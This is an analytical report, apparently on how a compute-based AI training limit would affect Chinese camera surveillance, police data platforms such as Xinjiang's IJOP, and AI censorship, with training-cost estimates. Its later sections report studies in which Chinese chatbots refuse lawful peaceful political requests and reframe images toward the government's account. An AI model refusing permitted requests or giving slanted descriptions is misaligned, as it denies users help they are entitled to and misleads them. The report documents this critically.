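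The biggest change is that officers can now search footage by typing a description. Older systems could find a person automatically only if the officer already had a picture. The newest products from Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, accept either. This helps police most when they do not know who they are looking for, because an officer can type in a witness's description of someone's clothing instead of watching hours of recordings.

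The cameras also raise alerts about behaviour. According to Olcott, engineers have trained them to recognise erratic driving, growing crowds, unauthorised entry and signs of a possible suicide attempt, such as someone lingering near a bridge. A tender from the police in Datong, a city in northern China, lists cameras that recognise a person's gender, posture and clothing. Several years earlier, Radio Free Asia had already reported on cameras that reacted to a banner.

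At a police equipment exhibition in Beijing in June 2026, companies promoted cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even detect "core motivation" (Zhang 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). There is good reason to doubt such claims. A New York Times reporter at another police technology conference found it hard to tell which products worked and which were hype aimed at winning contracts (*China's security state sells an AI dream*).

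The budgets Olcott found are modest. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan province, set aside 900,000 yuan (about $132,000) for 175 cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour, or roughly $760 per camera. The 12 tenders in the investigation ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. Analysts put the cost of the first generation of equipment at 300 billion yuan. If each of China's roughly 2,800 counties and urban districts spent 10 million yuan, the total would be less than a tenth of that. Twelve tenders are too few to represent the whole country, though, and one person who knew Hikvision's business expected spending to rise quickly.

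New AI cameras can cost up to three times as much as older ones, and some local governments have been late in paying for the equipment they already have. Some therefore keep their existing cameras, so the public would not notice a change, and replace only the servers between the cameras and the central data centre with "AI PCs" that analyse the video nearby.

The newest cameras analyse images on a chip inside the device. One source told Olcott that Shanghai Fullhan Microelectronics, a Chinese company, supplies these chips to Hikvision. Processing on the device speeds up alerts and cuts the cost of sending video to a data centre. It also puts much of the computation on street poles rather than in the large data centres that arms-control inspectors would look for first.

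Older tasks such as face recognition need little computing power. A typical recognition model uses about 24 billion operations to turn one face into a vector. A million faces would take 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, which a single H100 could do in less than half a minute at the speed that MIRI's drafters assume. Finding the faces in continuous video takes much more computing power, because the detector also has to process the many frames where nothing happens.

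### How much training the models need

Training runs each picture forwards through the model and then backwards to adjust the parameters. The two passes together take about three times as many operations as the forward pass alone. The total for training is therefore roughly three times the operations in one forward pass, multiplied by the number of pictures and by the number of times the developer goes through the whole collection.

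The ArcFace model that Drozdowski and colleagues tested has 100 layers. Its developers trained this design on 5.8 million photographs of about 85,000 people for about 16 passes. That training took 3 × 24 billion × 5.8 million × 16, or about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing helped to create a public collection of 42 million photographs. Training the same model on it for 20 passes takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a model twice as large would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰. At the drafters' assumed speed, one H100 could do the 6 × 10¹⁹ run in 17 hours. Real training would be slower, but even several days on one chip would cost little.

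Training a standard face model therefore takes roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP, between a thousandth and a hundredth of the 10²² that the draft agreement allows without permission. Object detectors are in the same range. YOLOv8, the detector in the Drishti design, takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train in its largest standard version.

Vision-language models vary much more, because developers build them in different ways. OpenAI's CLIP, published in 2021, learned to match pictures with captions. It converts pictures and sentences into vectors that can be compared, so software can rank video frames by how well they fit a description, much as it ranks faces. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures for 32 passes. The large version needs about 175 billion operations for each picture and caption, which works out at about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP for training. The smallest version needed less than a tenth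 of that.

A model that can also answer questions about a scene needs to include a language model. Developers can build one with little computation by connecting an existing language model to an existing vision model and training the combination briefly. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, was trained this way in about a day on eight Nvidia A100 chips, which can perform at most about 2 × 10²⁰ operations in that time.

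Alibaba took a compute-heavy route with Qwen2-VL in 2024, training its own language models further on 1.4 trillion tokens (small pieces of text or images). A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. That gives about 6 × 10²² FLOP for the 7-billion-parameter version and about 6 × 10²³ for the 72-billion-parameter one, not counting the original training of the language models.

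| Training run | Estimated FLOP | Under the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, 5.8 million photographs | 7 × 10¹⁸ | No permission needed |
| YOLOv8, largest standard version | 5 × 10¹⁹ | No permission needed |
| ArcFace design, 42 million photographs | 6 × 10¹⁹ | No permission needed |
| LLaVA-1.5, joining two existing models | Up to 2 × 10²⁰ | No permission needed |
| CLIP, large version | 7 × 10²¹ | No permission needed |
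| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters, visual stage | 6 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters, visual stage | 6 × 10²³ | Prohibited |

The last two rows treat the run as further training of an existing model. All of these figures could be wrong by a factor of two or three. The face recognition estimate would have to be at least a hundred times too low before a developer needed permission, but the large version of CLIP is close enough to the threshold for permission that a different way of counting could put it on the other side.

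### Which camera functions a ban would affect

A training ban of this kind would not affect face matching, number-plate reading or the alarms that flag ethnic minorities. Police could keep the models they have and commission better ones. Under a limit of 10²² FLOP, a company could train the ArcFace design for 20 passes on about 7 billion photographs, or five for every person in China. It would probably run out of good labelled photographs long before it reached the limit.

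Text search would mostly survive as well, since a company could adapt existing models to police footage without asking permission. 10²² FLOP is enough to train the smaller Qwen2-VL model on about 240 billion tokens, or some 240 million pictures at 1,000 tokens each. This is probably enough to teach it what Chinese street scenes, uniforms and vehicles look like from a pole-mounted camera. Olcott doesn't name the language models in Hikvision's cameras, but a chip inside a camera can run only a small model, and small models are the easiest to train within the limits. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

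The ban would slow upgrades that depend on much stronger general-purpose models. These might include software that follows an incident across several cameras for hours, or that can tell a man waiting for a friend on a bridge from a man about to jump. Behaviour alerts, like face recognition, produce many false alarms when they scan large crowds. If software wrongly flags one pedestrian in a thousand, a million pedestrians a day produce 1,000 false alerts, and hardly any of the people flagged will be in danger or dangerous. Companies that supply the police could lower that rate by training on their own footage. But if the remaining errors come from a poor understanding of what people are doing, a larger general model may be the only way to fix them, and building one would require approval or an exception.

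Larger models might not fix this, since much of what the police want to know about a stranger's intentions may not be visible on camera. For the next few years, late payments and cameras at three times the old price may hold back the upgrade more than any limit on training.

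## Police databases, prediction and language models

*China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* (Wang, 2025) reports that people in China must use their national identity cards to buy everything from SIM cards to tickets for stand-up comedy. Phone companies, railways, hotels and banks therefore each hold records about the same person under the same number. Police who obtain these records can combine them to learn much about a stranger that a camera can't show.

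The Ministry of Public Security launched the Golden Shield project in about 2000 to connect police databases across the country. According to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the ministry began in 2003 to adopt intelligence-led policing, a British model in which commanders analyse police records to decide where to send officers.

### From records to a list of names

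A police platform copies records from many sources into one database and links those that belong to the same person. It then uses rules or scores to select names to send to officers, whose reports are added to the database.

*Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) describes a 2018 handbook from Tsinghua University on how to build such a system. NetAskari is the pseudonym of a cybersecurity researcher who worked in China as a journalist. The handbook's design gives each person a hash value, a short code computed from several identifiers, so even someone without an identity card has a single entry. The handbook also reproduces screens from the police of Hunan, a province in central China. An officer there could track a person's hotel check-ins, train journeys and flights, look up bank records and see who had telephoned whom. The system warned officers when a "high risk" person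 arrived in their area. One screen counted the former convicts, drug addicts and members of ethnic minorities living in a district. An officer apparently needed only a login and internal permission, not a court order.

A rule consists of a condition and an action. For example, if a former prisoner checks into a hotel in this county, the software notifies the county police. Ordinary database software can do this without any AI. A score takes slightly more work, because the software gives each fact about a person a weight and adds up the weights:

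score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the fact is true of the person and 0 if it isn't, and each weight w sets how much that fact counts. Police can choose the weights by hand, or engineers can fit them to past cases. Fitting 100 weights to the records of 13 million people, with 100 passes through the data, takes around 10¹² FLOP. That is one ten-billionth of what the draft agreement allows without permission, and a laptop could do it in a few minutes.

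Joined records of this kind were still being found in 2026. *Sharp Eyes*, by NetAskari, describes an unsecured web page with a platform for tracking foreigners, which a developer had built for the police of Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing that co-hosted the 2022 Winter Olympics. Zheng reports that the platform can track a visitor down to their train seat. According to OODA Loop's summary of a news report, its nearly 12,000 entries include more than 700 foreign residents of the city and over 300 foreign journalists, some of whom had never been there. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) notes that the site looks like a demonstration but contains real people's details, including photographs that seem to come from visa applications. It is uncertain whether officers in Zhangjiakou ever used the platform.

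By combining data sources, police can identify people who have taken precautions against one of them. After the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police went to the homes of protesters who had covered their faces and had never dealt with an officer. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to systems that combine face recognition with phone trackers and biometric databases.

### The Xinjiang platform

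Outsiders know most about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police in Xinjiang introduced in the late 2010s. Human Rights Watch (2018) found it in procurement notices that the regional police had posted since August 2016. Kashgar, in the far west, appeared to be one of the first prefectures to use it regularly. A company owned by CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform. CETC had announced in March 2016 that it would build a program to predict terrorism from citizens' everyday behaviour.

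In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app officers used to communicate with the platform, and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it. The version they studied dated from November 2017. The app showed what officers had to record and what kinds of alerts they received, but the researchers saw very little of the central system because they had no password and did not connect to the police servers.

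The platform collected some of its data automatically, from cameras and checkpoints that recorded who passed and "wifi sniffers" that recorded the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also drew on electricity use and parcel deliveries, including X-ray photographs of the packages. Officials gathered the rest in person. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit households regularly, and those who used the app entered details such as height, blood type, car colour and religious and political status.

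The app listed 36 types of person for special attention. Some were religious, such as unofficial imams and people who had gone on pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission. Most of the behaviour that could attract attention had nothing to do with religion or ethnicity, like no longer using a smartphone, seldom using the front door, or suddenly moving house with the whole family. Officers also checked whether people used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp and Viber.

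The alerts, called "investigative missions", listed whom an officer should look into and why. A mock example in the app's code contained the name, identity number and phone number of a man who originally lived in Ürümqi, the regional capital, with instructions to find out whether he still lived there and to investigate his family. The officer would then record on a form whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further investigation. Depending on the threat they perceived, officials might send people to a camp or prison, or confine them to the area where they were registered. One woman told Human Rights Watch that officers had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that phones came with it installed in the country where he lived, and she sent a receipt for the phone. The authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards.

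Much of the platform seemed to follow simple rules. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, an officer had to investigate. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system did anything more sophisticated, but the authorities hoped it would. In 2017 CETC set up a laboratory in Ürümqi with police researchers, and the projects it considered funding included ways to use phone and checkpoint data to learn whom people met and where they went.

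The most demanding part was the labour. Each alert required an officer to go and ask questions, and the app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. One official lamented that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. Human Rights Watch doubted that the authorities could keep this up indefinitely.

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analysed a leaked list of detainees and concluded that the programme had arbitrarily selected Turkic Muslims for possible detention. The Intercept (2021) reported on a police database from Ürümqi that held millions of text messages and call records, along with shopping and banking data from Muslim minorities. The Intercept also found evidence that a public health-check programme had supplied biometric data to the police.

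An Associated Press investigation in 2025 reported that American companies to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state (Fortune, 2025). It drew on emails and a database leaked from a Chinese company called Landasoft, according to The Independent. The Denver Gazette reports that Landasoft, a former IBM agent, copied IBM's i2 analysis software to build a platform that tagged hundreds of thousands of people as potential terrorists. IBM replied that it had ended the relationship in 2014, had prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and had no record of selling i2 to the Xinjiang police. CETC was the contractor for the IJOP, so Xinjiang probably used software from more than one company.

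*Hardwired Repression* (2026), from the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), still refers to the IJOP in the present tense. The accompanying statement (C4ADS, 2026) cites regional government documents from 2024 and 2025 that mention American and Taiwanese technology in data-centre projects. The region has therefore continued to plan computing capacity, but none of these disclosures contains a newer version of the rules than the 2017 one.

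### Language models in police stations

By February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, some police bureaus were announcing that they had installed the company's models. The bureau in Weiyuan, a county in the north-western province of Gansu, wrote on social media that its new platform could combine video with sensor readings to analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. Ryan and colleagues found many similar announcements that year, often about predicting risks and dispatching officers. R1 accepts only text, so if Weiyuan used that model, other software must have converted the video into text, such as a list of number plates with times and places, before the model could process it.

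These announcements are the police's own claims, and officials had reasons to exaggerate. The central government was promoting an "AI+" programme to put AI into every part of public life, and installing DeepSeek was an easy way for officials to show support. In *DeepSeek*, Colville suspects that some local experiments were "more symbolic than substantive". Ryan and colleagues add that the companies selling the systems gain by exaggerating the systems' abilities.

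*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) gives a more modest account, based partly on Chinese police journals. Police were testing DeepSeek for combining case data, writing incident reports and advising officers at the scene. Most of these uses were still pilots in October 2025. The model mainly drafted documents and did other basic tasks, and local bureaus still relied on large numbers of staff.

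Police can use an existing language model to summarise case files and search records without training it further. A search program finds the relevant documents and passes them to the model with an instruction, such as to list every contact between two suspects in date order. This is probably how a county bureau with no AI engineers would use DeepSeek. The model can leave out facts or invent them, so an officer still has to check the summary against the file.

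Contracts are better evidence than announcements. Wang found that in 2024 SDIC Intelligence, a state-owned company, won a contract worth about $2 million to supply a county in south-western China with a platform that analyses where people go and when. It won a contract of similar value in Dongguan, a southern industrial city, to profile phone users by their movements, deliveries and contact books. Both purchases closely resemble the Hunan and Xinjiang systems, and neither requires a language model as Wang describes it.

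Much of the remaining evidence comes from sales pitches. At the conference that Wang attended, a manager from iFlytek, China's leading speech-recognition company, said its software could help police log and analyse emergency calls and could tell when a caller was describing a crime indirectly. He claimed that it recognised 202 Chinese dialects and 74 foreign languages. If it works as claimed, it would help dispatchers, who may not understand callers from other provinces. But recognising a dialect at a trade event is much easier than recognising it on a bad line with a frightened caller, and iFlytek described its work with police in minority areas as limited. Another company offered electricity meters that flag abnormal use in rented homes, an idea already used in the Xinjiang app.

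TechRadar's *AI to power China's policing future* relays claims from a Beijing police equipment exhibition in May 2025, where exhibitors showed language models, inspired by DeepSeek, for supporting investigations and identifying high-risk individuals. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also presented a tool for monitoring Telegram, a messaging app that China blocks. The institute said the tool had collected more than 30 billion messages and followed 70 million accounts. These figures come from the tool's maker, but the maker is part of the ministry. They suggest that language models would suit this work, since no police force could read that many messages by hand.

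### Why the predictions may not work

One obstacle is that many of the databases remain separate. An officer in Xinjiang handling an alert about someone who had disappeared from the records could choose "has left Xinjiang" from a menu. Human Rights Watch points out that a platform connected to its counterparts in other provinces would presumably have had this information already. NetAskari describes the provincial bureaus as notoriously fragmented and says the work of joining their data is unfinished.

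The data are also unreliable. Many officers lacked the training to enter records properly, though more records now arrive automatically from apps and sensors. Language models could help by recognizing that two differently written addresses are the same, or by extracting names from a badly typed statement. They can't correct a false report, and a fluent summary of one may make it more convincing.

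Nobody outside the police knows whether the scores predict anything, and the police may not know either. To test a risk score, researchers would have to record its predictions, leave the people it flagged alone and see who went on to commit a crime. In Xinjiang the authorities detained many of the people the platform picked out, so nobody can know what they would have done otherwise. If officials then count each detention as a successful prediction, the score will look accurate whatever it measures. Weights fitted to past arrests have the same problem, because they will reproduce past police decisions.

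The selection appears to have been very broad. In March 2019 the Chinese government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates of up to a million people in the camps around that time. Even if every arrest was justified, the camps may have held more than 70 times as many people as were arrested. If the camps were for prevention, as a defender could argue, the claim that the system targeted terrorists "with precision" is hard to sustain. Ryan and colleagues report that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow it without question.

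Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Wang that surveillance doesn't need to be very accurate to have the desired effect, because people who think they are being watched avoid doing anything the government might dislike. If she is right, the police can get much of what they want from a system with crude rules and many errors. Accuracy would still matter when officers have to choose which of several thousand alerts to follow up, and it matters a great deal to the people the system flags.

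### What it takes to adapt a model

Police who want more than search and summaries can train an existing model on their own text, for example to write reports in the official format or sort emergency calls by urgency. The rule of thumb that gave the cost of training Qwen2-VL applies here too:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A million police reports of 1,000 tokens each contain a billion tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model once on all of them takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹, or about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about one twenty-fourth of the draft agreement's 10²² FLOP threshold. At the speed its drafters assume, 16 H100 chips could finish the training in a little over seven hours. Three passes would take about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, still well below the threshold.

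The formula counts active parameters because some models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, so training it on the same reports would take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, half as much as the 70-billion-parameter model. For V3, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the estimate that Scher and colleagues use.

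A bureau would run out of useful text long before it reached the limit. With a 70-billion-parameter model, 10²² FLOP is enough to train on 24 billion tokens, or 24 million reports. Text is also scarce in minority languages. Ryan and colleagues find that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for monitoring, and that the state is paying for models that do better. Further training an existing 7-billion-parameter model on ten billion tokens of Uyghur would again take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

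The Telegram archive is the only police collection here that could exceed the limits. If its 30 billion messages average 30 tokens each, it contains 900 billion tokens.

| Existing model | Police text | Training FLOP | Under the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 billion tokens | 2 × 10²⁰ | No permission needed |
| 70 billion parameters | 1 billion tokens | 4 × 10²⁰ | No permission needed |
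| 70 billion parameters | 24 billion tokens | 10²² | At the limit for permission |
| 7 billion parameters | Telegram archive, 900 billion tokens | 4 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| 70 billion parameters | Telegram archive, 900 billion tokens | 4 × 10²³ | Prohibited |

The ministry would have little reason to train on the whole archive, most of which must be small talk and advertising. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on one percent of it would be enough to teach the slang and the evasions, and would take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The model could then process the other 99 percent without further training. These are rough estimates, but reasonable changes to the assumptions would not put an ordinary bureau's training over the limit.

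### What a ban would freeze

The training limits would not cover the rules, scores and joined databases, because these need almost no training. Police could also keep using their current language models and retrain them on local cases. A training ban would not take anyone off a watch list or stop Hunan's police from exchanging hotel records with another province.

A ban would stop the improvement that the police get from models built by others. DeepSeek built the reasoning model that Weiyuan's bureau used in the example above, at about 10,000 times the cost of the bureau's fine-tuning run. Under a ban, the police would have to rely on existing models and whatever new ones developers could build within the cap. Training on police reports can teach a model the right vocabulary and format, and perhaps the habits of a good investigator. It will do much less for a model that loses track of a long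 case file or misses a contradiction between two statements, because those failures come from limits in its general ability.

How much the police would miss such improvements depends on the task. The models of 2025 were probably good enough for drafting routine reports. A stronger model might read case files more reliably, but without an accurate record of which past predictions were right, it could do little to make risk scores trustworthy.

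## Censorship and the management of public opinion

The Cyberspace Administration leaves most censorship to private companies, so each platform must find and remove forbidden material at its own expense. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that the regulator can fine or close companies that fail to do so. Companies therefore want software that scans material quickly and misses little, and the largest now sell theirs to the rest.

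### A post's path through the filters

Someone in China might upload a photograph of a candle with the caption "Remembering 35 May". May has 31 days, so "35 May" means 4 June, the date in 1989 when the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing.

The platform's software first checks for banned words. Ryan and colleagues describe lists that cover typed text, words inside images and transcripts of speech. Some lists also block combinations of words that are harmless on their own. This caption would probably fail here, because "35 May" is an old code. If the user instead wrote "four days after the end of May", which is on no list, this check would miss it.

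The picture goes through a separate check. Matching software reduces it to a short code and compares that with the codes of banned pictures, much as a camera system compares faces. This catches copies of a famous photograph, sometimes after small changes, but the user took this picture at home, so it is unlikely to match.

Next, a classifier, which is a narrow model trained on examples of permitted and forbidden posts, gives the new post a probability for each forbidden category. In Baidu's Content Censoring Platform, which the search company sells to other firms, the operator sets thresholds on these probabilities. Depending on the score, the platform blocks the post, limits its spread or holds it for review.

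A language model can then review the doubtful cases. It receives the caption, the picture and a written rule, and judges whether the post breaks the rule. Baidu says it uses large models this way for borderline images.

Cases that remain uncertain go to human reviewers. Ryan and colleagues read 100 job advertisements from 2025 for these reviewers. Most offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), and employers asked for "political acumen" as well as basic computer skills. Reviewers also report the software's mistakes, and engineers use the corrections to retrain it.

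Instead of deleting a post that fails moderation, the platform can push it down the search results or show it to very few people, and the user may never notice. Tencent's system also gives each user a risk score and increases the penalty for repeated violations. It can check nicknames, group messages and internal announcements in workplace chat software. Platforms may refer serious cases to the authorities. Baidu reports working with the police on more than 100 criminal cases. These concerned fraud and cybercrime, but a platform could refer a political case in the same way.

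Most of this evidence comes from company marketing and job advertisements. It shows what the systems are for, but it gives no error rates.

### What language models add

Keyword lists and image matching find what censors have seen before. A classifier can generalise a little, but it learns from past examples, and people trying to avoid censorship keep inventing new expressions. Chinese engineers who spoke to Initium Media, a Chinese-language news outlet, compared the work to Whac-a-Mole.

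A language model is trained on a great deal of ordinary text, so it can work out meanings that nobody has labelled. It can infer that "May 35th" means 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and connect that date with a candle. It can also recognise that a post praising a local official for his "modest" third villa is a complaint. An engineer can change a censorship rule by rewriting a sentence of the model's instructions, whereas a classifier usually needs new examples and more training.

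The best evidence that existing models can make political distinctions comes from a study of chatbots, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four Chinese models political requests in Chinese and asked them to judge how far each request would help people organise. This is close to the judgement a censor makes, since earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors leave up a good deal of criticism but remove posts that could bring people together. Three of the models completed the task, and they correctly labelled criticism without any organising element 95 percent of the time.

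The fourth model, ByteDance's Doubao, refused to classify 62 of the 432 items. All 62 were about organising political activity in China. Its developers had trained it to avoid the subject, and it did so even when the task was to identify it. A company that wants to censor posts with a language model therefore needs a version that will classify forbidden material.

These results probably overstate how well the models would handle real posts, which are short and full of jokes, because the researchers wrote clear requests of about 55 words. Ryan and colleagues conclude that satire, coded speech and sudden changes in what the party considers sensitive still require people. Such changes may be the hardest to automate, because a model cannot infer from a post that a minister has just lost favour.

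The improvement is clearer for images. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered 14 famous images in several ways, including reducing them to outlines and silhouettes. For politically iconic images, the models' descriptions still repeated the government's account when only the silhouette remained, which suggests the models had recognised the subject. Image-matching software would probably have failed on a silhouette. The models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, small enough for a large platform to run cheaply.

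### The dataset on an open server

Censorship also depends on knowing what people are talking about, and Chinese officials call the work of finding out public opinion monitoring. China Media Project (2025) traces the industry to a 2007 scandal in which parents searching for missing children exposed brick kilns in Shanxi province that held more than 400 people in conditions like slavery. Anger spread online faster than officials could contain it. State media, universities and private companies then began selling early warnings, and by 2013 local governments were 57 percent of the customers.

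In early 2025 the NetAskari newsletter found hundreds of gigabytes of data from this kind of work on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. Each entry paired an article with the same instruction to a language model. The instruction began by addressing the model as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management". The model had to assign the article to one of 38 categories and return the answer in a format other software could read.

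Three categories had the highest priority: military affairs, current political affairs and social developments, which included emergencies and disputes over people's livelihoods. The only specific example in all 38 categories was Taiwan's political situation. The articles dated from 2024 and included a story about a doctor imprisoned for fraudulent diagnoses and advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. The collection also included state media announcements, because the model sorted articles by subject regardless of whether they were true or loyal.

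Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) puts the dataset at 300 gigabytes and 133,000 pieces of content. That is more than two megabytes per piece, far more than an article's text needs, so the files must contain much besides text or the count must cover only some of them.

The leaked instruction was for a language model to label articles for monitoring, and it included no order to delete them. The leak therefore doesn't prove that language models now censor the Chinese internet, as some accounts claim. Nobody has confirmed that Baidu owned the data or that a regulator chose the categories. The leak does show that someone had built a working system that used a language model to pick out the subjects most likely to cause unrest. A platform could easily connect that system's output to a tool that removes posts.

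### Rules that make chatbots censor themselves

Chatbots pose a different problem for the party because a company's own product may produce the forbidden content. The Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, make the provider responsible for that content. According to Pan and Xu, Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before release. By November 2025, CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia, had counted 611 registered services and 306 apps.

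A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these duties into numbers. Ryan and colleagues give the main ones:

- A developer must reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or undesirable.
- Staff must check at least 4,000 items from each body of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.
- The developer must keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 categories of risk, and the model must answer acceptably on 90 percent of a random 1,000.
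- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions that it ought to refuse, and fewer than 5 percent of the others.

The final requirement stops a company from protecting itself by refusing everything. The forbidden area is broad. For example, a test set that accompanied an earlier stage of the standard classes "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

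Companies meet these rules by filtering training data, training the model further to refuse or give the approved answer, and placing separate filters around the finished model. The regulator checks the results. Pan and Xu describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which one developer, BaiChuan, stopped using questionable data sources and others improved their blocking of political content.

The further training takes little compute. If a company wrote 100,000 approved answers of 1,000 tokens each and trained DeepSeek-R1 on them once, the training would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is a tenth of what training the model on a million police reports would take, so the company would need no permission under the draft agreement. If Beijing banned a new topic during a freeze, every chatbot in the country could comply within days.

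### What the chatbots refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine language models, 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five foreign models refused more than 3 percent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

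The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, which counts against the idea that Chinese models were simply worse. ChatGLM, the most open of the Chinese models, came out before the Interim Measures took effect. Pan and Xu caution that the timing doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals, since ChatGLM also had academic origins.

Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names. The four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the English requests set in China, compared with 24 percent of the same requests set in a foreign democracy and 28 percent of those set in an invented place. Kimi, from the company Moonshot, offered a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. The models also refused 54 percent of requests to organise in support of the government,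 compared with 42 percent of requests that only criticised it. The models seem to reflect the party's fear of independent organisation, even by its supporters.

American models showed a weaker form of the same pattern. They refused 23 percent of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy. Chinese origin is therefore not the only reason a model might refuse requests about China.

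Some of the blocking happens outside the model. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026) sent 80 sensitive questions in three scripts to five Chinese chatbots and recorded the traffic between the browser and the company's server. The services could stop a question on arrival, after a web search or while the answer was appearing. In simplified Chinese, Baidu's chatbot blocked 76 percent of the questions at least once in five attempts, Kimi 49 percent, DeepSeek 38 percent, Alibaba's Qwen 30 percent and Doubao 6 percent. These figures leave out refusals by the model itself, so Doubao may censor as much as the others.

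These outer filters can be crude. DeepSeek's filter repeatedly cut off the answer to "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because it contained Xi Jinping's name. A filter that only matches words treats factual statements and insults alike, and a better language model in its place would make fewer such mistakes.

The practice continued in some newer models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will write material for influence campaigns, found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of harmless requests and 18 percent of those critical of China. Moonshot's own servers blocked 55 of 200 China-critical requests to Kimi K3 before the model could answer. But ten of the 19 models tested treated the two kinds of request almost alike.

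### Testing the models with pictures

Ryan and colleagues extended this work to images. They assembled 200, of which 160 covered 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen killings, the Hong Kong protests and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the government has banned. The other 40 were controls. The researchers asked four Chinese and two American models to describe each image and explain its likely meaning in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated every test twice.

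Researchers reached two of the Chinese models through different hosting companies, which helped separate the models' behavior from the effects of the filters around them. Through Alibaba's international service, Qwen answered fewer than 30 percent of the prompts with sensitive images. Most failures were error messages about inappropriate content. An American company's copy of the same model answered 98 percent in English, 80 percent in simplified Chinese and 65 percent in traditional Chinese. Those refusals probably came from the model's training. Zhipu's GLM answered almost everything on American servers, so external filters seem to have caused most of its blocking.

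The external filters also blocked pictures unrelated to China. Alibaba's service answered only 85 percent of the prompts in a control group of pictures, mostly of protests outside China such as Black Lives Matter marches, while the American copy answered all of them.

Models that did answer often gave an altered account. Shown a Falun Gong protest in London, Ernie mentioned the group's persecution when asked in English. In simplified Chinese, it called the group a danger to public safety and told the user to resist cults. The comparison included only two American models, though, and ChatGPT also moderated its answers. DeepSeek's image model was small, so its vague descriptions may reflect weak ability more than censorship.

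Yang and colleagues tested nine models, seven of them Chinese, on a different set of 200 images and collected 21,708 responses. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of a description that favoured the government's account in every model, including the foreign ones. Across four generations of Qwen, such descriptions became more common while outright refusals fell, a sign that reframing is replacing refusal. The later Qwen models were also slightly larger, and the newest had a different design, so the trend may not come from a decision about censorship. If the trend continues, users will find it harder to recognise newer models as censored.

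### How much computing the screening takes

Running a model on a post takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. Suppose that a very large platform receives a billion posts a day, each 200 tokens long, and screens all of them with a 7-billion-parameter model:

10⁹ posts × 200 tokens × 2 × (7 × 10⁹) = 2.8 × 10²¹ operations a day

At the speed that MIRI's drafters assume, an H100 performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the platform would need 33 of them running at full capacity. Real systems need several times as many, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, people post more in the evening, and the model has to read its instructions along with each post. The table uses a rough multiplier of five to allow for this.

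| What the model reads each day | Tokens | H100s at full use | H100s with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every post (1 billion) | 200 billion | 33 | About 160 |
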